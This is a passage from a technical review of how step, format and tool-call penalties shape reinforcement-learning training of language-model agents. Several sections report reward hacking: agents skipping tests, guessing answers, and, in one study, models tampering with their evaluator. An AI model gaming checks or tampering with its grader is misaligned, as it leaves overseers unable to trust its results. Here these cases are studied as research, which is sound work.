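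Tool use can also collapse when the reward encourages it. In *FaithEyes* (2026), an agent received a bonus for helpful tool calls. In one version, it received the bonus only if its final answer was correct, and its calls dropped sharply towards zero and never recovered. According to the paper, the agent had no reason to use tools well on questions it couldn't yet answer. Basing the bonus on the calls themselves prevented the collapse. A fall to zero calls therefore doesn't by itself show that a penalty caused it.

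Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform penalty discourages tool use on questions where the model needs it. Their method makes the penalty depend on how often the model succeeds. If a fraction d of the attempts at a question fail, each attempt's reward is multiplied by

d + (1 − d) exp(−β(m − m₀))

where m is the number of calls, m₀ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, the penalty has 15/16 of its full effect. If only one succeeds, it has 1/16. At least two attempts in each group have no access to tools, and these are exempt from the penalty.

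On four sets of knowledge questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 2.08 calls per question and scored 51.6 on average, compared with 2.87 calls and 46.8 under ordinary GRPO. On mathematics, its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but its calls barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.99. The attempts without tools and a change in how the algorithm weights tokens may explain part of the gains. A model trained with REINFORCE++ and without this method made only 2.03 calls on the knowledge questions, though it scored lower, at 44.9, so the choice of algorithm alone can change the number of calls as much as this penalty did. The main comparisons don't include a uniform penalty, so they don't test the claim that such a penalty would suppress useful searches.

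The formula also has the unintended effect of penalizing badly formatted attempts less when they make more tool calls. These attempts receive a reward of −1, and multiplying −1 by a number below 1 makes it less negative.

Other researchers try to teach the model when a search is necessary. Li and colleagues describe two such methods, FrugalRAG and IKEA. FrugalRAG trains an explicit stop action, based on a trade-off between further searches and the model's confidence. IKEA rewards correct answers that use fewer searches, and it trains on a balanced mix of questions that the model can answer from memory and questions that it can't. If the model could answer every question from memory, it would never lose reward by refusing to search.

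### A controlled sweep in a small network

*Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan's student project for a Stanford course, shows the effect of penalty size more clearly. The agent, a network of about 6,000 parameters rather than a language model, chooses whether to think, calculate, look something up or answer. Without a tool, it answers correctly 90% of the time on easy tasks, 50% on medium ones and 10% on hard ones. With the right tools, it almost always succeeds.

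Srinivasan varied the penalty per tool call from 0 to 1, against a success reward of 1, with three training runs at each value. With no penalty, the agent made 1.29 calls per task and succeeded 99.8% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, it stopped using tools on easy tasks, where they raise the success rate by only 10 percentage points. At 0.3, it began to stop using them on medium tasks, and at 0.5 it used them only on hard ones. At 1, it never used them, and its success rate fell to 53.5%.

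These changes are expected if the agent weighs each call's penalty against the success it adds. On a medium task, tools raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points, but some tasks need two tools. Each call then adds only 25 points on average, which probably explains why the agent began to skip some medium tasks at a penalty of 0.3. Srinivasan chose the success rates in advance, so the result is partly built into the environment. The experiment adds evidence that PPO can find the thresholds, at least for a very small network.

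All versions also had a penalty of 0.01 for every step. The agent still called a tool on almost every task when calls carried no further penalty, because even on easy tasks the tool added far more than it cost. The main comparison shows a similar contrast between rewards:

| Reward, in addition to 1 for success and −0.01 per step | Accuracy | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 99.7% | 1.32 |
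| −0.05 per tool call | 98.5% | 1.00 |
| +0.1 per suitable call, −0.05 per unsuitable call | 98.0% | 8.09 |

The bonus in the last row was meant to teach the agent which tool to use, but the agent repeated suitable calls almost until the ten-step limit, because each call earned 0.1 and the step penalty subtracted only 0.01. The penalty in the second row removed about a quarter of the calls with a loss of 1.2 percentage points, which is a reasonable trade if calls are expensive.

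### Skipping tests and clarifying questions

A step penalty can discourage an agent from checking finished work because most checks find nothing wrong. Suppose a programming agent can submit its code at once or use one action to run tests. The tests reveal a fault in 10% of programs, the agent then takes three more actions to attempt a repair, and half of the repairs work. Testing therefore raises the success rate by 5 percentage points and takes 1.3 extra actions on average. At a penalty ratio of 0.01, the penalty for those actions is equivalent to losing 1.3 points of success rate, so the agent still scores better by testing, but at a ratio of 0.05 it is equivalent to losing 6.5 points, and the agent scores better by skipping the tests.

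The incentive to skip tests also grows as the agent improves. If only 2% of programs have faults, testing raises the success rate by 1 percentage point and takes 1.06 actions on average, so skipping it scores slightly better even at a ratio of 0.01. Skipping tests may be acceptable if a fault matters no more in practice than it does in the reward, but not if the remaining faults could delete a user's files.

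A check can also reveal a fault that the grader doesn't test for. If the grader uses only ordinary inputs, testing an unusual one doesn't affect the grade, so under any step penalty the agent gets a higher return by skipping that test. To detect this shortcut, an evaluator would have to run a broader set of tests than the grader uses. The tool-use experiments provide only indirect evidence of skipped checks. Some of the Python calls that OTC removed may have checked an answer the model had already worked out, but the total number of calls doesn't distinguish checks from calculations.

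A per-turn penalty similarly discourages clarifying questions when the training tasks leave nothing to clarify, because each question adds a turn without improving success. The harm would appear only later, for example when a user asks the agent to "book the usual hotel" and it picks one without asking which hotel they mean. Held-out tasks with complete instructions would miss this problem, so the evaluation also needs ambiguous tasks.

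The effect of a step penalty also depends on which actions it covers. If it covers only searches, the agent might ask the user for information it could have looked up. A per-turn penalty applies to both. A penalty encourages guessing when a guess is penalized less than getting the information that would make it unnecessary. In LMRL Gym's Twenty Questions, a wrong guess has the same penalty as a question that narrows down the possibilities, so guessing at random doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

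### Packing more into each turn

Packing k actions into one turn avoids k − 1 per-turn penalties, so it raises the return if it lowers the chance of success by less than k − 1 times the penalty ratio. With five actions and a ratio of 0.01, the chance of success can fall by up to 4 percentage points without lowering the return.

A penalty per tool call has a similar loophole, because the agent can put more into each call. In one example from Wang, Qian and colleagues, the PPO version of OTC wrote a more informative query where Search-R1 made several vague ones, while the GRPO version relied more on what the model already knew. A designer would want the longer query, as long as the search engine can handle it.

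Packing several actions into one turn does little harm when the actions don't depend on one another. Li and colleagues describe RAG-R1, which sends several searches in parallel, so it needs fewer rounds without losing accuracy. But to find where a film's director was born, an agent has to identify the director before it can search for the birthplace. If it packs both searches into one turn, it must guess the name. A test for this shortcut should include tasks where each action depends on the last observation, as in RAGEN's slippery Frozen Lake.

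### Reward hacking without a step penalty

Agents can also take shortcuts when there is no step penalty. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers that models reached by guessing, searching through candidates or checking a remembered answer instead of deriving it. They found such solutions for 2.2% of common mathematics problems, 28.3% of Olympiad problems and 37.4% of problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

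These figures depend on an automated judge. In a sample of 300 solutions, experts identified shortcuts in 35.2% and the judge in 32.4%. The judge found only 61% of the cases the experts had identified, so about a third of the solutions it flagged were ones the experts had accepted. The totals are similar because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the judge is more useful for comparing groups of solutions than for assessing a single one.

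People can also disagree about whether a method is a shortcut. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found primes whose product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. The method gives a user the factors efficiently, but it doesn't suit an examiner who wants to test a derivation.

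In a study by Ren and colleagues, an instruction not to take shortcuts lowered accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of problems with a correct answer and no detected shortcut fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Much of the lost accuracy therefore came from shortcuts, though some valid solutions disappeared too. The study used models that were already trained and didn't vary their training rewards, so it can't show why the models learned to guess. A step penalty could make shortcuts more or less common, since it would favour a quick guess but discourage a search through hundreds of candidates if each one took a separate action.

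Wu and Tang (2026) varied the training conditions in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small language models on programming problems with a reward for code that compiled and a larger one for passing every test, but no step penalty. They gave the models permission to alter the evaluator but did not suggest doing so. Both models tried to tamper with it early on, mostly failed, and returned to solving the problems. They later tampered with it successfully. The pattern recurred in five runs with each model.

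Wu and Tang made legitimate reward scarcer by limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Lower limits made successful tampering start sooner in both models. Easier problems prevented tampering in one model but not in the other, which still solved fewer of them. A step penalty could also make tampering start sooner if honest solutions took many actions and tampering took few, because it would reduce the reward for honest solutions more. Wu and Tang didn't test this, and their models tampered without a step penalty.

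The finding with the strongest causal evidence is that penalties on tool calls reduce tool calls, as in OTC's mathematics experiments and Srinivasan's sweep. The sweep also shows that a large penalty can make an agent guess when a tool would have helped. There is less evidence of this in language models, and it comes mainly from Wang, Qian and colleagues' unquantified trial of an additive reward and the collapse of the 27-billion-parameter baseline in *CARE-PO*. The argument that step penalties lead agents to skip tests, leave questions unasked and pack more into each turn is based on arithmetic. Tampering with the evaluator occurred without a step penalty.

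## Do step and format penalties produce well-formed but empty reasoning?

A format penalty depends on whether a response has the required tags, and a step penalty depends on how many actions the agent takes. Neither depends on whether the reasoning makes sense, so an agent can avoid most of both penalties with well-formed responses that explain nothing. Training often produces such responses, but it also produces them in tasks without a step penalty, so the step penalty can't be the whole explanation.

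### How the two penalties combine

In RAGEN's Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 for each action and 0.1 for output that lacks the reasoning and answer tags. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the format penalty applies to every malformed turn or only once per episode. The table shows what a failed attempt would return in each case, excluding box rewards.

| Five turns without solving the board | Return if the format penalty applies per turn | Return if it applies once |
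|---|---|---|
| Two actions per turn | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| One action per turn | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Malformed responses, no actions | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Correct tags, no valid action | 0, if only valid actions lose reward | 0, on the same assumption |

An agent that makes ten real moves and fails therefore scores lower than one that writes five malformed responses and never moves. The last row is uncertain because the paper doesn't specify what happens when the tags are correct but contain no valid action, for instance if the model writes "Jump". A valid move that has no effect still loses reward. In one episode printed in the paper, the agent walks into a wall twice and then pushes a box, and the turn loses 0.3.

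Attempting the task is still worthwhile if success is likely enough. An attempt that uses all ten actions and succeeds with probability p has an expected return of 10p − 1. This is better than five malformed turns when p is above 5% with a format penalty on each turn, or above 9% with a single format penalty, and better than five turns that incur no penalty when p is above 10%.

Small models can fall below all three thresholds. *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up from April 2026, uses the same step and format penalties. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in that paper solved at most 3.3% of Sokoban boards unless a filter selected its training data. At that success rate, taking ten actions earns an average return of −0.67, so even malformed responses would score better.

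GRPO would amplify this difference. If three attempts fail after ten actions and a fourth consists entirely of malformed turns, the malformed attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single success grouped with three equal failures.

All of this comes from arithmetic, and neither paper reports an agent that learned to fail in this way. One measurement suggests the opposite. In Sokoban, about 79% of the actions that RAGEN's trained 0.5-billion-parameter model took were effective, compared with 70% for GPT-4o, which had no training on the task.

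### How reasoning changed in RAGEN

RAGEN's clearest example of empty reasoning comes from its Bandit task, in which the agent chooses once between two options with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so Dragon is better on average. Before training, the model discussed what the names might suggest about the rewards. After 150 updates, it wrote things like "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason.

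Wang and colleagues call this pattern the *Echo Trap*. The model keeps reusing phrases that earned a reward earlier, its responses become more alike, and performance may eventually collapse. In the Bandit example, the model still chose correctly but had stopped justifying its choice. A step penalty can't have caused this, because the single-turn Bandit task has none.

Wang and colleagues also looked for warning signs of collapse, including a fall in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task. In Frozen Lake under PPO, the spread dropped sharply around update 40, and the average reward collapsed around update 90. In Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around update 70, and the reward peaked 50 updates later. In Sokoban, the only one of these tasks with a step penalty, the spread and the average reward fell together around update 10, so the spread gave no warning. One task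 isn't enough to show that the penalty caused this.

Another sign was entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next token is. It declined steadily in healthy training and tended to jump or fluctuate when reasoning collapsed. Spikes in the size of the gradient came later, around update 90 in Frozen Lake, 110 in Sokoban and 170 in Bandit, and training rarely recovered.

With a step penalty, attempts that all fail can still receive different rewards, so anyone monitoring training should look for a spread in rewards that is small compared with the reward for success, rather than one of exactly zero.

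The reward can also reinforce wrong reasoning. In one Sokoban episode, the box was directly above the agent, and the target was one square up and one to the right of the box. The agent wrote that it had reached the target and needed to "push the target". It tried to move right twice, hit the wall both times, and then pushed the box up. On its next turn, it planned to push a box on its left. There was no box there, but the agent happened to walk round to the correct side of the actual box. It then solved the board by moving right twice.

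If such an episode scored above its group's average, GRPO would make the false statements more probable along with the useful moves.

In this case the step penalty favours better planning. The agent solved the board in eight moves, but four (up, left, up, right) would have been enough. Both solutions earn the same reward for success, so the penalty gives the shorter one a return 0.4 higher. That difference is small compared with a success reward of 10, although GRPO would amplify it in a group where every attempt succeeded. The printed episode lists a reward of 1 for the final turn, which doesn't match the stated scheme. If training used that value, the 0.4 would matter much more.

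### Is the step penalty responsible for shorter reasoning?

In Sokoban, the average length of the model's reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. Reasoning shrank by about the same proportion in Bandit, so a penalty that favours short episodes, though a plausible cause, may not explain the decline.

| Task | Step penalty | Tokens before training | After 100 updates | After 200 updates | Decline |
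|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.1 per action | 307 | 105 | 90 | 71% |
| Bandit | none | 66 | 26 | 18 | 73% |
| Bandit with misleading names | none | 69 | 34 | 31 | 55% |

Reasoning can therefore shrink without a step penalty. The penalty may still have contributed in Sokoban, because the two tasks differ in too many ways for the similar percentages to rule this out. It applies to moves, not tokens, so any effect on reasoning length would be indirect.

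*RAGEN-2* is a closer comparison because its Frozen Lake task has many turns but no step penalty. Output became shorter there too, as it did in all eight training runs whose output lengths the paper plots, including Sokoban and several tasks with images.

The format penalty is harder to rule out because RAGEN's training settings include it for both Sokoban and Bandit. It doesn't directly favor shorter reasoning, since long and short reasoning both satisfy it. Wang and colleagues suggest format penalties as one way to encourage structured reasoning, but reasoning still shrank with such a penalty in place.

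Their main explanation is that the reward for the final outcome is often the same whether a model reasons coherently or succeeds by trial and error. Reasoning that doesn't improve the outcome therefore earns no additional reward. The Sokoban results fit this explanation. A model trained to reason solved 21.5% of the 256 test boards, and one trained without reasoning solved 20.7%, a difference of two boards. On boards drawn with unfamiliar symbols, the model trained without reasoning solved more, 26.2% compared with 18.8%.

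This explanation fits Bandit less well, because reasoning helped there. In a test with new names, the model chose the better option every time with reasoning and 81% of the time without it. Its reasoning still shrank, perhaps because it needed less once it had learned which kinds of names went with the better option. RAGEN's averaging over tokens could also have favoured short successes in both tasks, whatever the reasoning contributed. Reasoning stayed longer in the misleading version, where the names pointed towards the wrong choice, which supports the idea that difficulty matters.

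The token counts probably include text outside the reasoning. A Bandit model trained without reasoning still averaged about 12 tokens, roughly the length of a tagged answer. If the other counts include the same text, reasoning declined more steeply than the table shows.

### Template collapse

Short reasoning can still be useful if it is specific to the problem. On a Sokoban board with the target above the box, "push the box up" describes what this board requires, while "I should push the box to the target" could apply to any board. A model might phrase the general statement in dozens of ways, so its responses would look varied even though none depended on the board.

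*RAGEN-2* calls this *template collapse* and uses a standard identity from information theory to distinguish it from ordinary repetition:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the input (everything the model has seen so far), and Z is the reasoning it writes next. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety of reasoning written for the same input, which researchers usually track as entropy. I(X; Z), the *mutual information*, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero.

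The paper estimates mutual information by testing whether each piece of reasoning can be matched to the input that produced it. Suppose a batch contains eight boards and sixteen pieces of reasoning for each. The model being trained calculates how probable each piece is as a response to each of the eight boards. A piece counts as a match if it is most probable for the board that produced it. Generic reasoning would match only by chance, about one time in eight.

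A second version of the measure uses the probabilities themselves. It takes the average log-probability per token given the correct input and subtracts the corresponding average under a mixture of all the inputs in the batch. It then divides the result by a running standard deviation to make values from different stages of training comparable. Neither version requires another model or additional episodes.

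*RAGEN-2* compared these measures with success rates across runs that differed in regularization and training-data filtering. The second version, applied to reasoning from the whole episode, had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, where +1 would mean that runs with more mutual information always succeeded more often. The correlations for entropy ranged from −0.11 to −0.14, so runs with higher entropy tended, if anything, to succeed slightly less often.

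A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, accounting for about 15% of the variation in the runs' ranks. The filter may explain some of that correlation, since it tended to raise both success and mutual information. The paper's Sokoban runs also included large exceptions. The most successful filtered run in one comparison peaked at 45% success, but only 36% of its reasoning matched the correct board. In a run that filtered by response length, 91% matched, but success peaked at 16% before the run collapsed. Mutual information is therefore better at detecting generic reasoning than at predicting how well an agent will do.

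Some runs combined nearly perfect formatting with low mutual information, which is the closest result to well-formed but empty reasoning. A format penalty can ensure that the reasoning tags are present, but a model can avoid the penalty completely while writing text that has little to do with its input.

### The role of low reward variance

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to groups of attempts with similar rewards, because the reward then contributes little to the update. The update also includes terms that don't depend on the reward, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for unpredictable output. These terms apply in the same way to every input, so if they dominate the update, they can erase the differences between responses to different tasks.

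The argument rests on an upper limit for the reward's part of the gradient, g:

‖g‖ ≤ √Var(R | X) · √E[‖s‖²]

Var(R | X) is the variance of the returns for one input, and s is the gradient of an attempt's log-probability. As the variance approaches zero, so does the bound on g. In the paper's measurements, the reward's part of the gradient was larger for groups with more variance, while the regularization part stayed about the same.

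This limit assumes that advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which can keep the update large even when the returns barely differ, as in the earlier example of four failures on one board. The paper also found that reward gradients can remain substantial when variance is near zero, while carrying almost no useful information.

Its solution is to train only on the groups with the most varied returns. In the main version, the filter ranks groups by variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%. With PPO, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's peak success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, it raised the rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on Frozen Lake from 70.9% to 67.9%.

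The paper attributes the drop on Frozen Lake to all the groups having similar variance, so the filter could not clearly separate useful groups from useless ones. In Sokoban, some groups varied a lot and others hardly at all.

A more direct experiment trained four Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the groups.

| Groups used for training | Reported spread of returns | Peak success | Mutual-information measure |
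|---|---|---|---|
| Most varied quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Least varied quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

Mutual information falls steadily from the top quarter to the bottom, but success drops only between the second and third quarters, although *RAGEN-2* describes both as falling steadily.

### Could differences in step count mislead the filter?

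With a step penalty, *RAGEN-2*'s filter could select some groups because their attempts differed in length rather than in whether they succeeded. The paper doesn't test this directly, so this is an inference from its method and figures.

The small penalties affect the standard deviation of returns, which the filter uses to rank groups. In one set of Sokoban groups with four attempts each, the smallest reported standard deviation was 0.05. Four returns have exactly this sample standard deviation when three are equal and the fourth differs by 0.1, and one additional action or one format error would be enough to cause that difference.

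The bottom half of the table probably consists of such groups. Even one success in sixteen attempts would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5, far above 0.2, so the attempts in these groups must have nearly all failed or nearly all succeeded. Any remaining differences probably came from step and format penalties. Models trained on these groups alone did poorly.

This comes closest to testing learning from small penalties alone, but it can't show that the penalties did harm. Some of the groups may have had no variation, and the runs may have done poorly because they had no examples of success to learn from.

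When some attempts succeed, the filter should usually discard groups whose attempts differ only in length. Suppose a batch has eight boards with sixteen attempts each. One board has a single success, and the attempts at the other seven all fail after slightly different numbers of actions. The reward variance is about 6.25 for the board with the success and perhaps 0.04 for each of the others. That board accounts for more than 90% of the total variance, so the filter keeps only that one.

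If the filter added up standard deviations instead of variances, it would keep seven of the eight boards, because the values would be about 2.5 for the board with a success and 0.2 for each of the others. The paper's formula uses variance, but the spreads it reports look like standard deviations. For example, the largest value for a Sokoban group of four attempts is 6.52. If two attempts succeed and score about 11 points more than the two failures, the standard deviation is about 6.4 and the variance about 40.

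In one Sokoban experiment, the filter kept an average of 3.2 boards out of eight, and success rose from 12.9% to 23.6%. If step counts distorted which boards the filter kept, they didn't prevent a large improvement.

The filter gives less protection when nothing in the batch succeeds. It keeps a share of whatever variance there is, so if all eight boards vary about equally in step count, it keeps all of them. Without the small penalties, the variance would be zero and there would be nothing to reinforce. Batches with no successes are common only when the policy is very weak. If each of the 128 attempts had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 53% of batches would contain no success, compared with about 1% at a success rate of 3.3%.

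In such a batch, the step penalty encourages the agent to make fewer moves, whatever the board. The agent can do this without looking at the board, so the penalty gives it no reason to write reasoning that depends on the board. This could add to template collapse, although no experiment has isolated the effect.

*RAGEN-2* tests another source of misleading variance by making Frozen Lake increasingly random, so that returns depend more on luck. The filter clearly helped at up to 50% randomness but had lost its advantage by 80% to 100%. Differences in step count consistently favour shorter attempts, so they could push the policy in that direction, whereas luck would mostly add noise.

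### Experiments with format penalties

Dilkes and colleagues used much harsher format penalties than RAGEN. Their prompt asks for four tagged sections, for observing, thinking, planning and acting. The penalty is 0.5 for each missing, unnecessary or wrongly nested tag, and for any text after the final tag. The reward for reaching the goal in Frozen Lake is only 1. Omitting the plan removes both an opening and a closing tag, so if each counts separately, the penalty is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. A plan that contains only a stock phrase incurs no format penalty.

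The penalty for long responses adds to this pressure. All four sections have to fit into about 180 tokens, and generation stops at 200, so a model that reasons at length may be cut off and also lose reward for missing tags. The safest response has a little text in every section. These penalties apply to each response and add up over an episode, so a second malformed turn loses reward too.

Training on Frozen Lake raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score from −0.16 to 0.57. The game itself never gives a negative reward, so the negative starting score must come from penalties for invalid actions. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to write valid commands, and the rest from better navigation. Models trained on another game, Snake, also improved on Frozen Lake, but only from −0.21 to 0.05. They may have learned to give valid commands without learning to reach the goal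 often.

The Snake models also showed that training can make an agent less responsive to its instructions. They had learned to collect apples for points. Dilkes and colleagues also tested them on a version of the game in which apples took points away, with a prompt that included this rule and an instruction to avoid apples. The model that did best on the ordinary game did considerably worse on this version than the untrained model, although the average change across eight training runs was small compared with the differences between runs. The reward for apples during training is enough to explain the worse performance. The study did not measure whether the reasoning had become generic, and it included no model trained without the format penalties, so its results can't show what those penalties did.

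In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues, a different group from RAGEN's, built up a training method for ALFWorld one component at a time. They first trained the model to imitate its own high-scoring episodes, which raised the success rate by 20.7 percentage points. They then added a fixed penalty for missing tags, badly nested tags or text outside the tags, which raised it by another 7.3 points. A later penalty for moving too far from a reference model added 18.1 points.

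These gains depend on the order in which the components were added. A model that had already learned the format by imitation might benefit less from a format penalty. The gain is also no larger than the effect of some routine tuning, since changing a single setting in other algorithms moved success by about 3 to 22 points. Still, it is some evidence that a format penalty can help an agent finish its tasks. *ARLArena* attributes the benefit to frequent feedback early in training and fewer invalid episodes.

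The comparison measures success, not the content of the reasoning, so the 7-point gain doesn't show whether the reasoning became more useful, became less useful or stayed the same. Finding out would require training models with and without the format penalty, then using a measure such as *RAGEN-2*'s to test whether their reasoning still depended on the task. Testing whether the two penalties interact would also require training models with and without the step penalty under each format setting.

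## What are the alternatives to a fixed step penalty, and how do they compare?

A fixed step penalty lowers the return of every long episode, including long failures. Some alternatives reward fast success without favouring fast failure, and others reward progress instead of speed. The table compares them on a 5-step failure, a 5-step success, a 20-step failure and a 20-step success. Success gives a reward of 10 in every row.

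| Scheme | Short failure | Long failure | Short success | Long success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 per step | −0.5 | −2.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Success reward discounted by 0.99 per step | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 8.26 |
| Same discount, with −10 for failure | −9.61 | −8.26 | 9.61 | 8.26 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per step, in successful episodes only | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
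| 1 for each of three milestones | 0 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The milestone row assumes that the short failure reaches no milestones and the long failure reaches two. The last row assumes no discounting and a potential of zero at the start and end of the episode, so the shaping changes the rewards of individual steps but not their total.

In four of the rows, every failure returns 0. If all the attempts in a group fail, GRPO has no differences in return to amplify, so the agent doesn't learn to fail quickly, but it doesn't learn anything else from that group either.

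### Discounting the success reward

A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks a reward for each step the agent has to wait for it. Seen from the start of the episode, a success after T steps is worth

Rγ^(T−1).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, each extra step removes 1% of the remaining value, which is close to a penalty ratio of 0.01. A failure is worth 0 however long it takes, so giving up never scores better than an attempt with some chance of success.

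The discount can still favour a quick policy over a reliable one. In the earlier example, a careful policy succeeds 90% of the time in 9 steps and a quick one succeeds 80% of the time in 3. With γ = 0.99, the careful policy scores higher, at 83% of the success reward compared with 78%. With γ = 0.9, the quick policy scores higher, at 65% compared with 39%. At that discount, an immediate guess that is right 39% of the time scores as well as a policy that always succeeds in ten steps.

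In *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) tested how discounting affects an agent in a guessing game. The agent had to find a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several discount factors (γ). With γ = 0.9, it learned binary search, which never needs more than six guesses. With γ = 0.999, the agent in their printed example used all ten guesses, including one repeat, without finding the number.

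At γ = 0.999, finishing in five turns instead of ten raises the value of success by only about 0.5%, so the discount gave the agent little incentive to finish sooner. Binary search is also both the fastest strategy and the most reliable one within ten guesses. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a strong discount affects behavior when speed and reliability conflict.

The training algorithm in this experiment, a version of REINFORCE, computes a discounted return for each turn and then normalizes the returns across all turns in the batch. Suppose a batch contains two successful episodes, one with 3 turns and one with 10, each earning a reward of 1 at the end, with γ = 0.9. The average return over the 13 turns is 0.71. The first six turns of the longer episode have returns below that average, so the update discourages them even though they led to a success.

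Liu, Sims and colleagues argue that multi-turn GRPO can't use discounting to encourage shorter solutions, because it treats the whole interaction as a single action and so fixes the discount factor at 1. A designer can still apply a discount to the success reward before passing it to GRPO. For four successful attempts that take 6, 8, 10 and 10 actions, with γ = 0.99, the advantages are 1.51, 0.29, −0.90 and −0.90, almost the same as with a fixed step penalty.

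*Kimi Researcher*, Moonshot AI's account of its research agent, describes a reward discount that varies by step. In a correct episode of T steps, step i receives rγ^(T−i), where r is the outcome reward. With a reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, the last step always receives 10, while the first receives 9.61 in a 5-step success and 8.26 in a 20-step one. The discount is meant to encourage shorter searches, but the description of the design doesn't show how much shorter they became.

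Moonshot AI applies the decay only to correct episodes. If it also decayed the penalty for failure, a late failure would score better than an early one, as the fourth row of the table shows. With rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, an agent that is wrong more than half the time would then raise its expected return by delaying its answer.

Discounting may explain why penalizing wrong answers affected tool use differently across tasks in *GEM*. Changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 led the agent to overuse its search tool on HotpotQA questions, but didn't increase tool use in mathematics. Liu, Sims and colleagues state that the two rewards have the same optimal policy in theory. That holds without discounting, but their settings list a discount factor of 0.9 for question answering and 1 for mathematics. A wrong answer on the fifth turn of a HotpotQA episode would therefore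 count as −0.66 instead of −1, so the agent could reduce the penalty by searching before it answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

### Charging only successful episodes

A designer can also subtract a fixed amount per step only when the agent succeeds. In the table, this gives nearly the same returns as discounting, but the two differ when episodes are long or the penalty is large. Suppose success gives 1 and each step of a successful episode subtracts 0.1. An agent that has taken nine steps and needs two more would get a return of −0.1 by succeeding and 0 by giving up, so it does better by giving up. An ordinary step penalty doesn't cause this problem, because the agent has already lost 0.9 for its first nine steps whatever it does next.

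A designer can keep the reward for every success above zero by capping the penalty, as *RetroAgent* does at 0.3 for excess calls, or by multiplying the success reward by a positive factor, as OTC does. Discounting has the same effect.

A step penalty applied only to successful episodes doesn't discourage an agent from looping until it reaches the step limit. If those failures waste a lot of computing time, the designer could add a penalty for repeated observations.

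### Milestone and turn-level rewards

Milestone rewards distinguish between failures by how far the agent got. In the table, the long failure scores 2 because it reached two milestones, while a fixed step penalty would rank it below a short failure that achieved nothing.

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often a 7-billion-parameter model received such rewards in TextWorld. The untrained model solved 29% of the tasks.

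| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (task completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The most frequent rewards helped with both algorithms, but with rewards at the middle frequency, PPO did no better than the untrained model. The paper concludes that designers should match the frequency of rewards to the algorithm. An unlucky training run could also produce this dip, so the result needs repeating.

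One experiment used GRPO to train a model on SWE-Gym, a set of software-repair tasks. A reward for passing every test left the model's score almost unchanged, at 4.2% compared with 4% before training. A reward equal to the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. Rewards based on tests written by another model led to scores of 7.2% and 9.3%.

The paper calls these scores success rates, but it also describes its SWE-Gym metric as the share of tests passed. If the scores are shares of tests passed, the best-performing agent was evaluated on the same quantity it was rewarded for raising, and the gain in fully solved tasks could be smaller.

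How an algorithm assigns intermediate rewards also matters. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, studied a two-turn task in which a 7-billion-parameter model searched Wikipedia and then answered a question. They gave intermediate rewards for a working search and for results that contained the answer. When they added these to the final reward and gave both turns the same advantage, the model answered 33.5% of validation questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 50.1% when they instead compared the searches separately and used those comparisons only for the first turn.

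With an outcome reward alone, the model stopped making working tool calls, and its score fell from 4.7% before training to zero. This collapse isn't inevitable, since Search-R1, the baseline in the OTC experiments, learned to search with a reward for correctness alone.

The separate comparison requires several samples at every turn before the last, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight samples and five turns, it needs 8⁴, or 4,096, attempts at one task. Every attempt in a group must also have the same number of turns, so the method can't compare a short solution with a long one. PPO doesn't need this branching, because its critic estimates the return from each turn. Wei and colleagues report that per-turn rewards also worked best with PPO.

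### Learned step rewards

When a task has no obvious milestones, a second model can learn which steps tend to lead to success. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train such a model on pairs of successful and failed episodes. It learns to make the successful episode more probable than the failed one. The reward for action a in state s is then

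β log(π_φ(a | s) / π_old(a | s))

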